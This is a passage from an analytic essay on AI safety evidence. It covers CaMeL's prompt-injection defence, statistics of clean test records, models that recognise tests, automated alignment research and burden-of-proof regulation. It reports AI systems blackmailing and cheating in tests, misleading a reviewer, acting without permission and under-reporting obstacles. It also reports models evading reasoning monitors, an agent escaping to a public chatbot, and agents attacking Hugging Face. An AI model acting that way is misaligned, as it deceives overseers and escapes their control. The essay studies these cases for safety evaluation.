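They also block legitimate work, because some users do want an agent to read a file and act on it. Garby and colleagues report that another team found a similar result on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its rules on, and that team's own system completed 8. The team remarked that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it to go, so a better interpreter couldn't recover all the lost tasks. A user could approve the blocked actions one by one, but that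 brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark chosen untrusted values as acceptable when it writes the program. With GPT-5.2, their system completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a request to make whatever payment a file specified. When they removed the model's ability to mark values as acceptable, the system blocked that attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

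The zeros in the table are weaker evidence for CaMeL than they seem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that AgentDojo's attacks are weak and that a simple filter can stop all of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warn that stronger attacks might succeed, and note that other researchers' large-scale attempts worked at least some of the time against every leading model tested. The argument that the email can't add an action is a better reason to trust CaMeL, because it also covers emails that nobody has tried.

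### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

That argument covers one agent, but many systems now have agents that give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, with the optional rules off, and found that the system as a whole could still go wrong. One agent included untrusted text from a database in its message to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction from its user.

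They also prove that a system with two or more agents and at least one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity even when every agent has it individually, which seems to be a problem for CaMeL. But the proof assumes that an agent can put text it has read into its instructions to another agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues then designed a version in which it can't. Each message has one part for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. The impossibility proof was useful because it showed which ability the designers had to remove.

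The repair worked on their benchmark. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the repaired version. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If that pattern holds, CaMeL will lower completion rates less as models improve, though five models are not many to judge by.

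Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't see the screen and its program has to prepare for every pop-up and page that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports that these programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. The paper's system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

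Foerster and colleagues' system also had no rules about where values could go, because such rules are hard to write for a screen. An interpreter can have a rule for "send email", but a click might do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. They could still guarantee that the agent stayed within its program, but not that it would take the right branch, since a misleading screen might fool the model that reads it.

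### The model or the whole system

CaMeL can protect a system built from language models even if David C is right that the models will never reliably separate instructions from data. It gives the email to a model that can't act and keeps it from the model that plans. David C evidently sees no conflict either, since he advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the language model and cites Debenedetti and colleagues' paper as one of the first major publications on doing so.

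Someone who says that nobody can fix prompt injection therefore has to say whether they mean the model or the whole system. If they mean the model, CaMeL doesn't refute them, and only a model with a reliable boundary would. If they mean the whole system, they have to show what is wrong with CaMeL's argument. They could produce an email that makes the program do something outside its steps, or argue that a useful general assistant has to act on instructions in untrusted text. The lost tasks on AgentDojo give the second argument some support.

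CaMeL's defenders have to be just as specific. They can support the claim that CaMeL stops an email from adding actions to the program well, at least for a single agent whose interpreter works. They can't do the same for the claim that CaMeL solves prompt injection, which its designers reject.

B might cite CaMeL as proof that an inspector can work, but CaMeL assumes that the planning model is trying to do what the user asked, whereas B's inspector has to guard against the planner itself. Garby and colleagues' theorem comes closer to what B needs. Even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the program, the program can do only what the rules on its tools permit, unless it marks untrusted values as acceptable. B would still have to write rules under which no permitted sequence of actions does serious harm.

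## What can tests show, and do the results carry over to stronger systems?

Suppose B writes those rules, builds the inspector and tests it on 300 harmful plans, and it blocks all of them. An inspector that lets through one harmful plan in a thousand would still have about a 74% chance of passing the same test.

### What a clean record shows

Let p be the share of harmful plans that the inspector lets through. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

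(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. B's 300 clean trials therefore support "below 1%", because an inspector with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

How reassuring a clean test record is depends on how many times the inspector has to work. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be high enough to cause about three failures in the next n uses. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely should put the chance of no failures in those n uses at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or only about one half. CaMeL's record of no successful attacks in 629 attempts puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.5%, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark.

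Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this by flying, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying continuously for some 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two independent control systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A manufacturer can test a rate of one in 100,000. But the calculation holds only if the systems are independent, and a shared power supply could disable both at once. B could likewise use two inspectors. If each misses 1% of harmful plans, together they will miss one in 10,000, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

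### Searches, and models that recognise a test

Test sets often break the independence rule by including reworded versions of the same case. If B wrote ten harmful plans and reworded each 30 times, the 300 results might provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

Random tests are even less informative when an opponent is looking for flaws. Suppose that one harmful plan in a million gets past the inspector. A test of 300 random plans would almost certainly miss it, and it would rarely come up in random use. But someone trying to get past the inspector will study the rejections, change the plans that came close, and can reuse any plan that works. The 3/n rule limits how often failures occur by chance, so it can't be used to estimate how long a determined person would take to find one. A failed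 search by skilled attackers would be better evidence than 300 random trials, if the attackers were likely to find any flaw that existed.

A model that can tell when it is being tested is harder still to deal with. Let r be its failure rate in real use and q the share of tests it recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Its failure rate in tests is then r(1 − q), and n clean tests support only

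r < 3/(n(1 − q)).

For example, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 98% of tests (q = 98%) and behaves well in those. It would fail only 0.2% of tests and have a 55% chance of passing 300 in a row. After 300 passes, a tester who didn't know about q would report a misbehaviour rate "below 1%", when the justified conclusion is only "below 50%". If q is 100%, running more of these tests doesn't help.

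### Who checks the results

An author who tests his own design may also miss the same flaws in testing that he missed when designing it. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University wants safety research to have stricter rules about this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July preprint, Navaie (2026) argues that most AI research has to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even when somebody tries to make it. Most research also reports average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases. Many possible harms would be irreversible, and a model might hide its faults during testing. Navaie therefore concludes that "the burden of proof is sharply asymmetric and precautionary", and that people should examine every safety claim as though it were false.

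Navaie cites the aviation target only as an analogy. Advanced AI lacks the accident records needed to make such a number meaningful, its failure modes are not well defined, and the systems keep changing. Navaie's preprint instead proposes eight rules, one of which would require anyone making a major safety claim to commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it.

Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations. Only the four papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and such tests are the subject of that work.

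The pilot covered only ten papers. Navaie's upper bound for the share of papers citing independent checks is 27.8%, close to the 30% that the 3/n rule gives. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and Navaie describes the pilot as indicative. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. A new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so the pilot's result may partly reflect that papers come out before anyone checks them. It still supports the modest conclusion that readers shouldn't assume a new safety claim has been independently tested.

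As in the ladder case, the asymmetry affects how carefully to check a claim that people will rely on, not whether the claim is true. An outside check is just as useful when a paper reports something alarming, because a badly designed test can make a harmless model look dangerous.

### Can present systems count against predictions of doom?

Better tests of today's models would do little to settle the dispute between A and B if A's claim is only about much stronger models. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems, and call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask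 for an example of an evil superintelligence. Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions four years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models in an online appendix, which lists cases of AI systems blackmailing people in test scenarios, cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and, in the case of xAI's Grok, praising Hitler. They say they would expect this behaviour if training produces "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, and rare. They add that people use AI in millions of unfamiliar situations every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. They argue that dismissing this because the model might be pretending is like suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office.

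S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, replied that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them. A model with dangerous goals would therefore gain nothing by trying, and it may well detect when someone is testing it, so people can learn little from its good behaviour now. S.K. also thought some behaviour really was alien, such as one ChatGPT version's obsession with spirals.

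The point about good behaviour is mostly right, but good behaviour is still weak evidence against the claim that current training gives models dangerous goals, at least for anyone who would have counted bad behaviour as evidence for it. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on that claim. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no plotting so far is 90% if the claim is true, because the models are waiting, and 99% if it is false. Seeing no plotting then lowers the 50% to about 48%, while seeing some would have raised it to about 91%. Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour as evidence, so they should concede at least those two percentage points.

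The dispute over which behaviors are alien is less useful, because neither side said what would count as alien before looking at the cases. Flattery and cheating are human behaviors, but that doesn't make them safe in a system that people can't correct.

Barnett and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the strange behaviour that models show when given hostile inputs. They see no reason to expect that future systems will face inputs chosen by an adversary, but any agent sent to read email is exposed to them.

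### The attempt nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on present systems can't settle the matter because engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, but need them to work afterward. *AGI Ruin* makes this point about the first try that matters.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar middle range, powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Developers could watch for problems during that period and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when each model was generally easier to direct than the last. Cars and aeroplanes became safer in much the same way.

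A model's abilities can rise smoothly without a matching rise in visible trouble. For example, a model might be willing to seize power only if it thought it had a better than even chance of success. As its real chances rose from 1% to 10% to 40%, it would behave perfectly, and its developers would have nothing to correct. But this would require the model and every copy of it to judge their chances accurately. They would also have to accept the risk that developers might replace them with a model that has different goals before their chances were good enough. Some models would probably misjudge their chances or decide not to wait, which would give people a warning. It is hard to predict how many warnings people would get or whether they would act on them.

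There could be a first dangerous attempt without a sharp line between before and after. The improvement up to GPT-5 shows that developers can fix faults that somebody notices, but it is little evidence that they can fix faults that a system has a reason to hide.

### Two colleagues who read the evidence differently

Two Anthropic researchers have written about what they think recent models show. Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, after circulating a version inside the company. Jan Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", around the turn of the year.

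Leike was nervous early in 2025 because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets, and several of the models they trained this way lied or cheated in tests. By the end of the year he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system puts the model in a difficult situation, such as being about to be shut down, and tries to get it to misbehave, while another judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in these audits in September than its predecessors had in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Fairly simple additions to the training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail, to "essentially 0".

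Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and he checked whether the models were merely recognising the tests. When his colleagues found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more suspicious of being tested, they removed it, and the model became both less suspicious and better behaved. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a less suspicious model would behave worse. But it comes from one model and one company, and Leike doesn't give the number of trials behind "essentially 0", so nobody can work out how far above zero the true rate could be.

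Hubinger agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned", but he worries that developers haven't met the hard parts yet. People can still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong, but they won't always be able to. In early 2024 he had listed three ways training could go wrong and given a probability of catastrophe for each.

| How training might go wrong | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
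|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models have gone on behaving like predictors |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that people can easily spot |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested, because developers have done little training of this kind |

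The table also partly answers Barnett and colleagues. Hubinger wrote down a worry, saw relevant evidence from real models, and lowered his estimate. The third row contains a prediction that training models to pursue money or influence over long periods will make them seek power and fake good behaviour. Developers will be able to check this before anyone builds a superintelligence. People who share his pessimism could make more predictions that can be checked this early.

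Some replies to Hubinger's post were more optimistic than his own view, and others were more pessimistic. One commenter thought alignment was much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge-builders do. He argued that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since progress has been smooth and training is expensive. Hubinger replied that the present level of effort is working, but that the problem is likely to get substantially harder. Another commenter said that nobody could verify a clever solution by testing it on "AIs too stupid to kill us". One reader also disputed the claim that there is little evidence about the hard parts. The reader noted that today's models are intelligent without being ruthless optimisers, although some earlier arguments had suggested that the two would go together.

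That last point should somewhat lower a reader's confidence in arguments that any capable system must be ruthless, but it doesn't show what long training on real-world goals will produce.

Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder. He expects to succeed if it is only as hard as a steam engine. Even that isn't very comforting, since Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698 and a boiler explosion still killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905. Engineers did learn to make boilers safe, but they could keep trying after many explosions.

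### Handing the problem to an AI

Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce, and that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. He is hopeful because he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that such a model could find any answer people could have found, and that people could follow its work because alignment is their own field. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", but he thinks people should keep working on the hard parts too, because the automated researcher has to be aligned first and a race between companies might leave it too little time.

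A reader of Leike's post objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If a field were staffed by copies of one model, they would all make the same mistakes in small judgements throughout the work, such as which results to plot. Leike suggests replicating the interesting results many times, which would catch flukes but not an error that every copy shares. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though those models learn from much the same text.

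Some critics' case against relying on AI to solve alignment doesn't depend on which parts of the problem are hard. They argue that a company with this plan has in effect admitted that it doesn't expect to solve the problem itself. It is using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could kill everyone. People usually underestimate problems they don't understand and overestimate methods they haven't tried, so the critics conclude that nobody should risk so much on this method. The best defence they can see is that a less careful company would otherwise build the AI first. They also object that companies publish these plans without saying how dangerous they are, which makes it harder to agree on a slowdown.

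These are good reasons not to build a superintelligence relying on the plan. They are weaker reasons to think the plan would fail, since the same could have been said of the first attempt at almost anything. They are no reason to avoid testing the plan on a small scale.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a small-scale Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models that anyone can download. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying injected prompts. Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. They shared their results and tried again.

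The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests of each fault using the geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so a method couldn't score well by improving results on only one. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also withheld one further test of each fault from the automated researchers.

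The leading method beat the original model on the held-out test for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always worked in automated multi-turn audits. This is evidence that the results carry over to larger models, though those models were still small by current standards. "Mitigated" does not mean "cured", since the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparison runs on flattery.

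Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience of safety research. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the automated researchers. The people had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the automated researchers' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

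A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most cases involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight were attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved each proposal. None of the winning methods was among the 39. The 2.4% is a minimum because the reviewer that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the count would miss any trick that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

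The experiment most relevant to stronger systems is a shorter one in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise a score on the same kind of audit.

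Readers should now be fairly confident that AI can reduce a known, measurable fault in a small model, and somewhat more hopeful about current large models. The study should change their view of superintelligence very little. It fits what Leike says about progress wherever people can measure it, but Hubinger already expected to manage faults that are easy to detect. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that flawed human judgement could miss an automated researcher's errors in such work. Even ten successes out of ten would allow a failure rate of up to 26% if the ten were a random sample of alignment failures, and they weren't, because Chen and colleagues had to choose faults that already had tests.

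### A model that failed its tests

A month later, some tests of a frontier model went badly. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less "lazy" than before, meaning less likely to give up on a hard task, and Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and preventing this unsafe behaviour. A model that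 tries harder to finish a task may also try harder to get round obstacles.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model did worse than the old one on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations. Without the names or the failure rates, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this as an example of the process they describe, in which a company tests a model, finds a problem and holds the model back. It also counts against the idea that each version will behave better than the last, which readers might have inferred from Leike's figures for 2025. It is only weak evidence for Hubinger's deeper worry, because these faults were visible.

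Problems are also easier to catch in time in a release than in an agent that is already working. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

Shelving models that fail a test also changes which models are left. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 are safe, 30 are unsafe in ways that tests reveal, and 10 are unsafe but hide it. Shelving the 30 is well worth doing, since it lowers the unsafe share from 40% to about 14%. But the remaining 10 unsafe models all hide it, so repeating the same tests would not reveal them.

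OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews its official safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, since a similar score is weaker evidence if the model recognises more of the tests. The formula with q supports his point about the score. If a model recognises 90% of tests instead of 80%, the same clean record supports a bound only half as strong. The formula can't show whether the model's behaviour in real use has become worse.

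### Testing whether results carry over

Researchers can at least test how well results carry over between systems they already have. Hubinger recommends "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular fault. Because they know what the fault is, they can check whether an audit finds it or a new training method removes it. He says this work is critical for producing evidence that the hard problems are real. A commenter pointed out that a good experiment could equally show they aren't. If researchers trained models to run a business over many simulated years, looked hard for power-seeking and found none, Hubinger would have to lower the 20–25% in his third row.

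A record of past successes has the same weakness as any short run of trials. If a safety method has carried over to each of the last five generations of models, the exact version of the 3/n calculation allows up to a 45% chance of failure at the next one, and that figure holds only if the next generation is like the others. A reason to expect the method to carry over, like the one behind CaMeL, is therefore worth more than one or two more successes.

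B could test the inspector by having a colleague train a series of planners, each stronger than the last, to get one harmless but forbidden action past it. The colleague doesn't tell B which action, and B doesn't change the inspector during the test. If the share of attempts that succeed stays near zero as the planners improve, A has to explain why a stronger planner would do better. If it rises from 1% to 4% to 15%, B should stop claiming that the inspector will hold against systems cleverer than its checkers.

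## How should the cost of a mistake change the evidence required?

Suppose the tests go well and even A now thinks the inspector has a 95% chance of working. That would be plenty for a spam filter but far too little for an airliner. How sure people need to be before they rely on something depends on what they gain if it works and what they lose if it doesn't.

### When is a fix good enough to rely on?

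Let p be the probability that the inspector works, G the gain from relying on it if it works, and L the loss if it fails. The alternative is to leave the system switched off, which gains and loses nothing. On average, relying on the inspector is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L/(L + G).

When G is 1, p has to be above 50% if the loss from a failure is also 1, above 99% if the loss is 99, and above 99.9% if it is 999. A's 95% is enough only in the first case.

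The threshold also determines how much evidence B needs. A 30% chance that the inspector works means odds of 3 to 7, and a 99.9% chance means odds of 999 to 1. To move someone from 30% to 99.9%, B needs results 2,331 times as likely from a working inspector as from a flawed one. Suppose a working inspector passes every test, and a flawed one has a 10% chance of failing each test, independently of the others. The table shows how many tests in a row the inspector would have to pass.

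| Loss if the inspector fails (gain = 1) | Probability needed | How much likelier the results must be from a working inspector | Clean tests needed, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 times | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 231 times | 52 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,331 times | 74 |

Raising the loss from 99 to 999 adds only 22 tests, but this assumes that every test has an independent chance of exposing the flaw. If 1% of flawed inspectors would pass any number of these tests, perhaps because the planner recognises them and behaves well, a clean record can never be more than 100 times as likely from a working inspector as from a flawed one. B could then never show more than about a 97.7% chance that the inspector works, however many tests it passed. To go higher, B would need a different kind of evidence, such as an argument from the design.

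The threshold is far lower if the developers will run the system with or without the inspector. If adding the inspector costs 1 and prevents a loss of 999 when it works, it is worth adding once p is above 1/999, or about 0.1%. If the developers then relax their other precautions, they are relying on the inspector, and p must meet the higher threshold.

### When is a fix worth researching?

Research funding that costs c and is worth V if the fix works pays for itself when

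p > c/V.

If c is 1 and V is 50, the threshold is 2%. A fix with a 30% chance of working is well worth funding, because the research returns 15 on average for a cost of 1. If success gained 1, relying on the same fix would lose 0.4 on average if a failure cost 1, and 69 if it cost 99.

A therefore has to show that the inspector's chance of working is below 2% to end the research, but only that it is below 99% to stop a deployment in which failure would mean a loss of 99. An argument that puts the chance at 5% is enough to stop the deployment but not the research.

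Some research is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't depend on sandboxing alone (using software to wall a model off) to contain highly capable models. Anyone who trains or tests such a model already relies on containment, so the cost of research should include the risk that containment fails. If an experiment has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 99, its expected cost rises from 1 to about 2, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%.

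### Where the formulas run out

People may disagree about p. When the argument began, A might have given alignment a 3% chance and B 40%. Both estimates are above 2% and below 50%, so A and B could have agreed to fund the research but not rely on the result, without settling their disagreement. They would have had to settle it if the threshold lay between their estimates, as it would for a fix that gains 3 and loses 1. The formula doesn't determine whose estimate a group should use, or the values of G and L. A company that wants to sell the system has a reason to overestimate G and underestimate L.

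As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and if people count extinction as an infinite loss, no fix is ever good enough. But refusing every fix also carries an infinite expected loss, because a world without advanced AI could still end, perhaps in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. The formula can't compare two infinite losses, so it works better with a large finite number. If failure would kill all eight billion people and success would save a million, the chance of failure has to be below about 1 in 8,000. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter, and people disagree about how to count them.

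Waiting may also have a cost. If leaving the system off loses D, the threshold falls to

p > (L − D)/(L + G).

Suppose deploying a fix gains 1 unit if it works and loses 99 if it fails. Deploying it is then worthwhile only if the probability that it works is above 99%. If waiting would lose 10 units, that threshold falls to 89%. A company with a rival close behind it will tend to think that the loss from waiting is large.

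Waiting can be better even when a fix has passed the threshold for relying on it, because waiting can produce evidence. Suppose a fix has a 99.5% chance of working, and relying on it gains 1 if it works and loses 99 if it fails. The threshold is then 99%, and relying on the fix now is worth 0.5 on average. If a year's delay would reduce the gain by a fifth but show for certain whether the fix works, waiting is worth about 0.8.

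### Should developers have to show that their systems are safe?

When AI companies began letting outside teams check their models for dangerous abilities, some people assumed that a model was safe if the teams found nothing. In a 2023 forum debate, one critic called this a dangerous precedent. The critic wanted developers to be required to produce evidence of safety, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

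Developers should have to show that their systems are safe. They know those systems best and employ many of the people most able to test them, so letting them wait for outsiders to find problems rewards them for not looking. Makers of houses, bridges and children's toys already have to meet safety requirements. A brief outside search that finds nothing is also only weak evidence of safety.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator list the kinds of catastrophe an AI system might cause and set a maximum probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its own activities keep the risk below those limits. The paper's example limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Developers could support their case with evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how they trained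 it, and about their own security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one suggested test, developers would receive 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they think someone is watching. All the models' outputs would look the same, so the developers would have to identify those models by examining their internal workings.

By the formula for reliance, 1 in 100,000 is the right limit on the risk of failure if failure would do about 100,000 times as much harm as success would do good. If failure would kill eight billion people, the matching benefit is 80,000 lives saved. The example would be clearer if it specified a time period, since 1 in 100,000 a day is a far higher risk than 1 in 100,000 a year, but the paper offers the figures only as illustrations.

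A more serious difficulty is that an argument for such a low risk has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a mistake, in which case the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Nuclear regulators ask for reactor designs with an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and they can check the calculations against decades of experience with pumps, valves and whole reactors. AI developers have no comparable experience against which to check a calculation of the risk from a model trying to escape control.

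Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also have reviewers treat a system as unsafe until its developer convinces them otherwise. Their illustrative limit is annual, with the chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people kept below 1 in 10 million a year. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about systems with much more dangerous abilities. They also cite critics who think safety cases create false confidence, and say there is little empirical evidence about how well safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they work.

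### Is that a ban under another name?

Several people in the 2023 debate objected that nobody can prove an AI system safe, or even say what a proof would look like. They argued that a rule requiring proof would therefore ban AI development if officials enforced it literally. If officials didn't, companies might have to file a 6,000-page "proof" that only a firm with a large compliance department could write. Or they might have to prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

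Part of this objection confuses the burden of proof with the standard of proof. Developers could bear the burden under a low standard or a high one, and only a very high one would amount to a ban. One supporter suggested a "burden of evidence" instead, which a developer might meet by reporting how hard people had tried to break the model. That would be much easier to meet, but a regulator would still have to specify how much effort is enough. The objection is right that a law which assigns the burden without setting a standard leaves that decision to whoever enforces it.

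A rule can be reasonable even if nobody can satisfy it yet. If a failure would do 999 times as much harm as a success would do good, and nobody can be more than 99.9% sure that the system won't fail, holding it back is the right decision. Applying the same rule to a chess program would be absurd, because its failure would do very little harm. Regulators can avoid this by applying the rule only to systems above some level of capability.

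Those judging a proposed fix should also accept arguments about how the model was trained, not only the results of outside tests. It may be harder to catch a capable model that is hiding something than to train one with nothing to hide, and a rule that recognised only outside tests would give developers little reason to improve their training.

Another objection is that earlier technologies would have failed the test. Many safety rules came after decades of experience and visible harm, and if inventors had first had to prove that electricity or cars were safe, people might have gone without them for a long time. One participant in a later debate proposed dividing the burden of proof, so that critics must first show that a technology could in principle cause great harm, and its makers must then show that each version is safe. The participant thought that critics of AI had already met their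 burden, and said that nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the makers of nuclear weapons to guard against accidents.

That division is sensible because it gives critics a burden of production, which protects inventors from having to answer every vague fear, and gives developers the burden of persuasion on the question they are best placed to answer. It would also have spared the developers of most earlier inventions from having to prove them safe, because few people could have made a serious argument that, for example, a car might end civilisation. The opponent in that debate accepted the division but argued that it supports checking individual systems, as regulators check drugs, rather than a general pause. His critics replied that a general pause with exceptions for systems shown to be safe is nearly the same. Developers need permission under both policies, and the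 main difference is how hard it is to get.

Drug regulation is also the usual example of how mistakes in either direction can do harm. Wrongly approving a drug may kill patients, and wrongly rejecting or delaying a good one leaves other patients untreated. People rarely complain about excessive caution in aviation, where it mostly costs money. AI is probably more like drugs than aircraft, because some systems would do a great deal of good. That is a reason to estimate D honestly, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the public.

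### The precautionary principle

Rules like these are versions of the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective protection just because they lack full scientific certainty. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

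The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Forbidding nuclear power avoids meltdowns but may mean burning more coal. Strict drug approval prevents side effects but leaves some people without treatment. Taken literally, the principle forbids the activity, the ban on the activity and everything in between. Sunstein thought it seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

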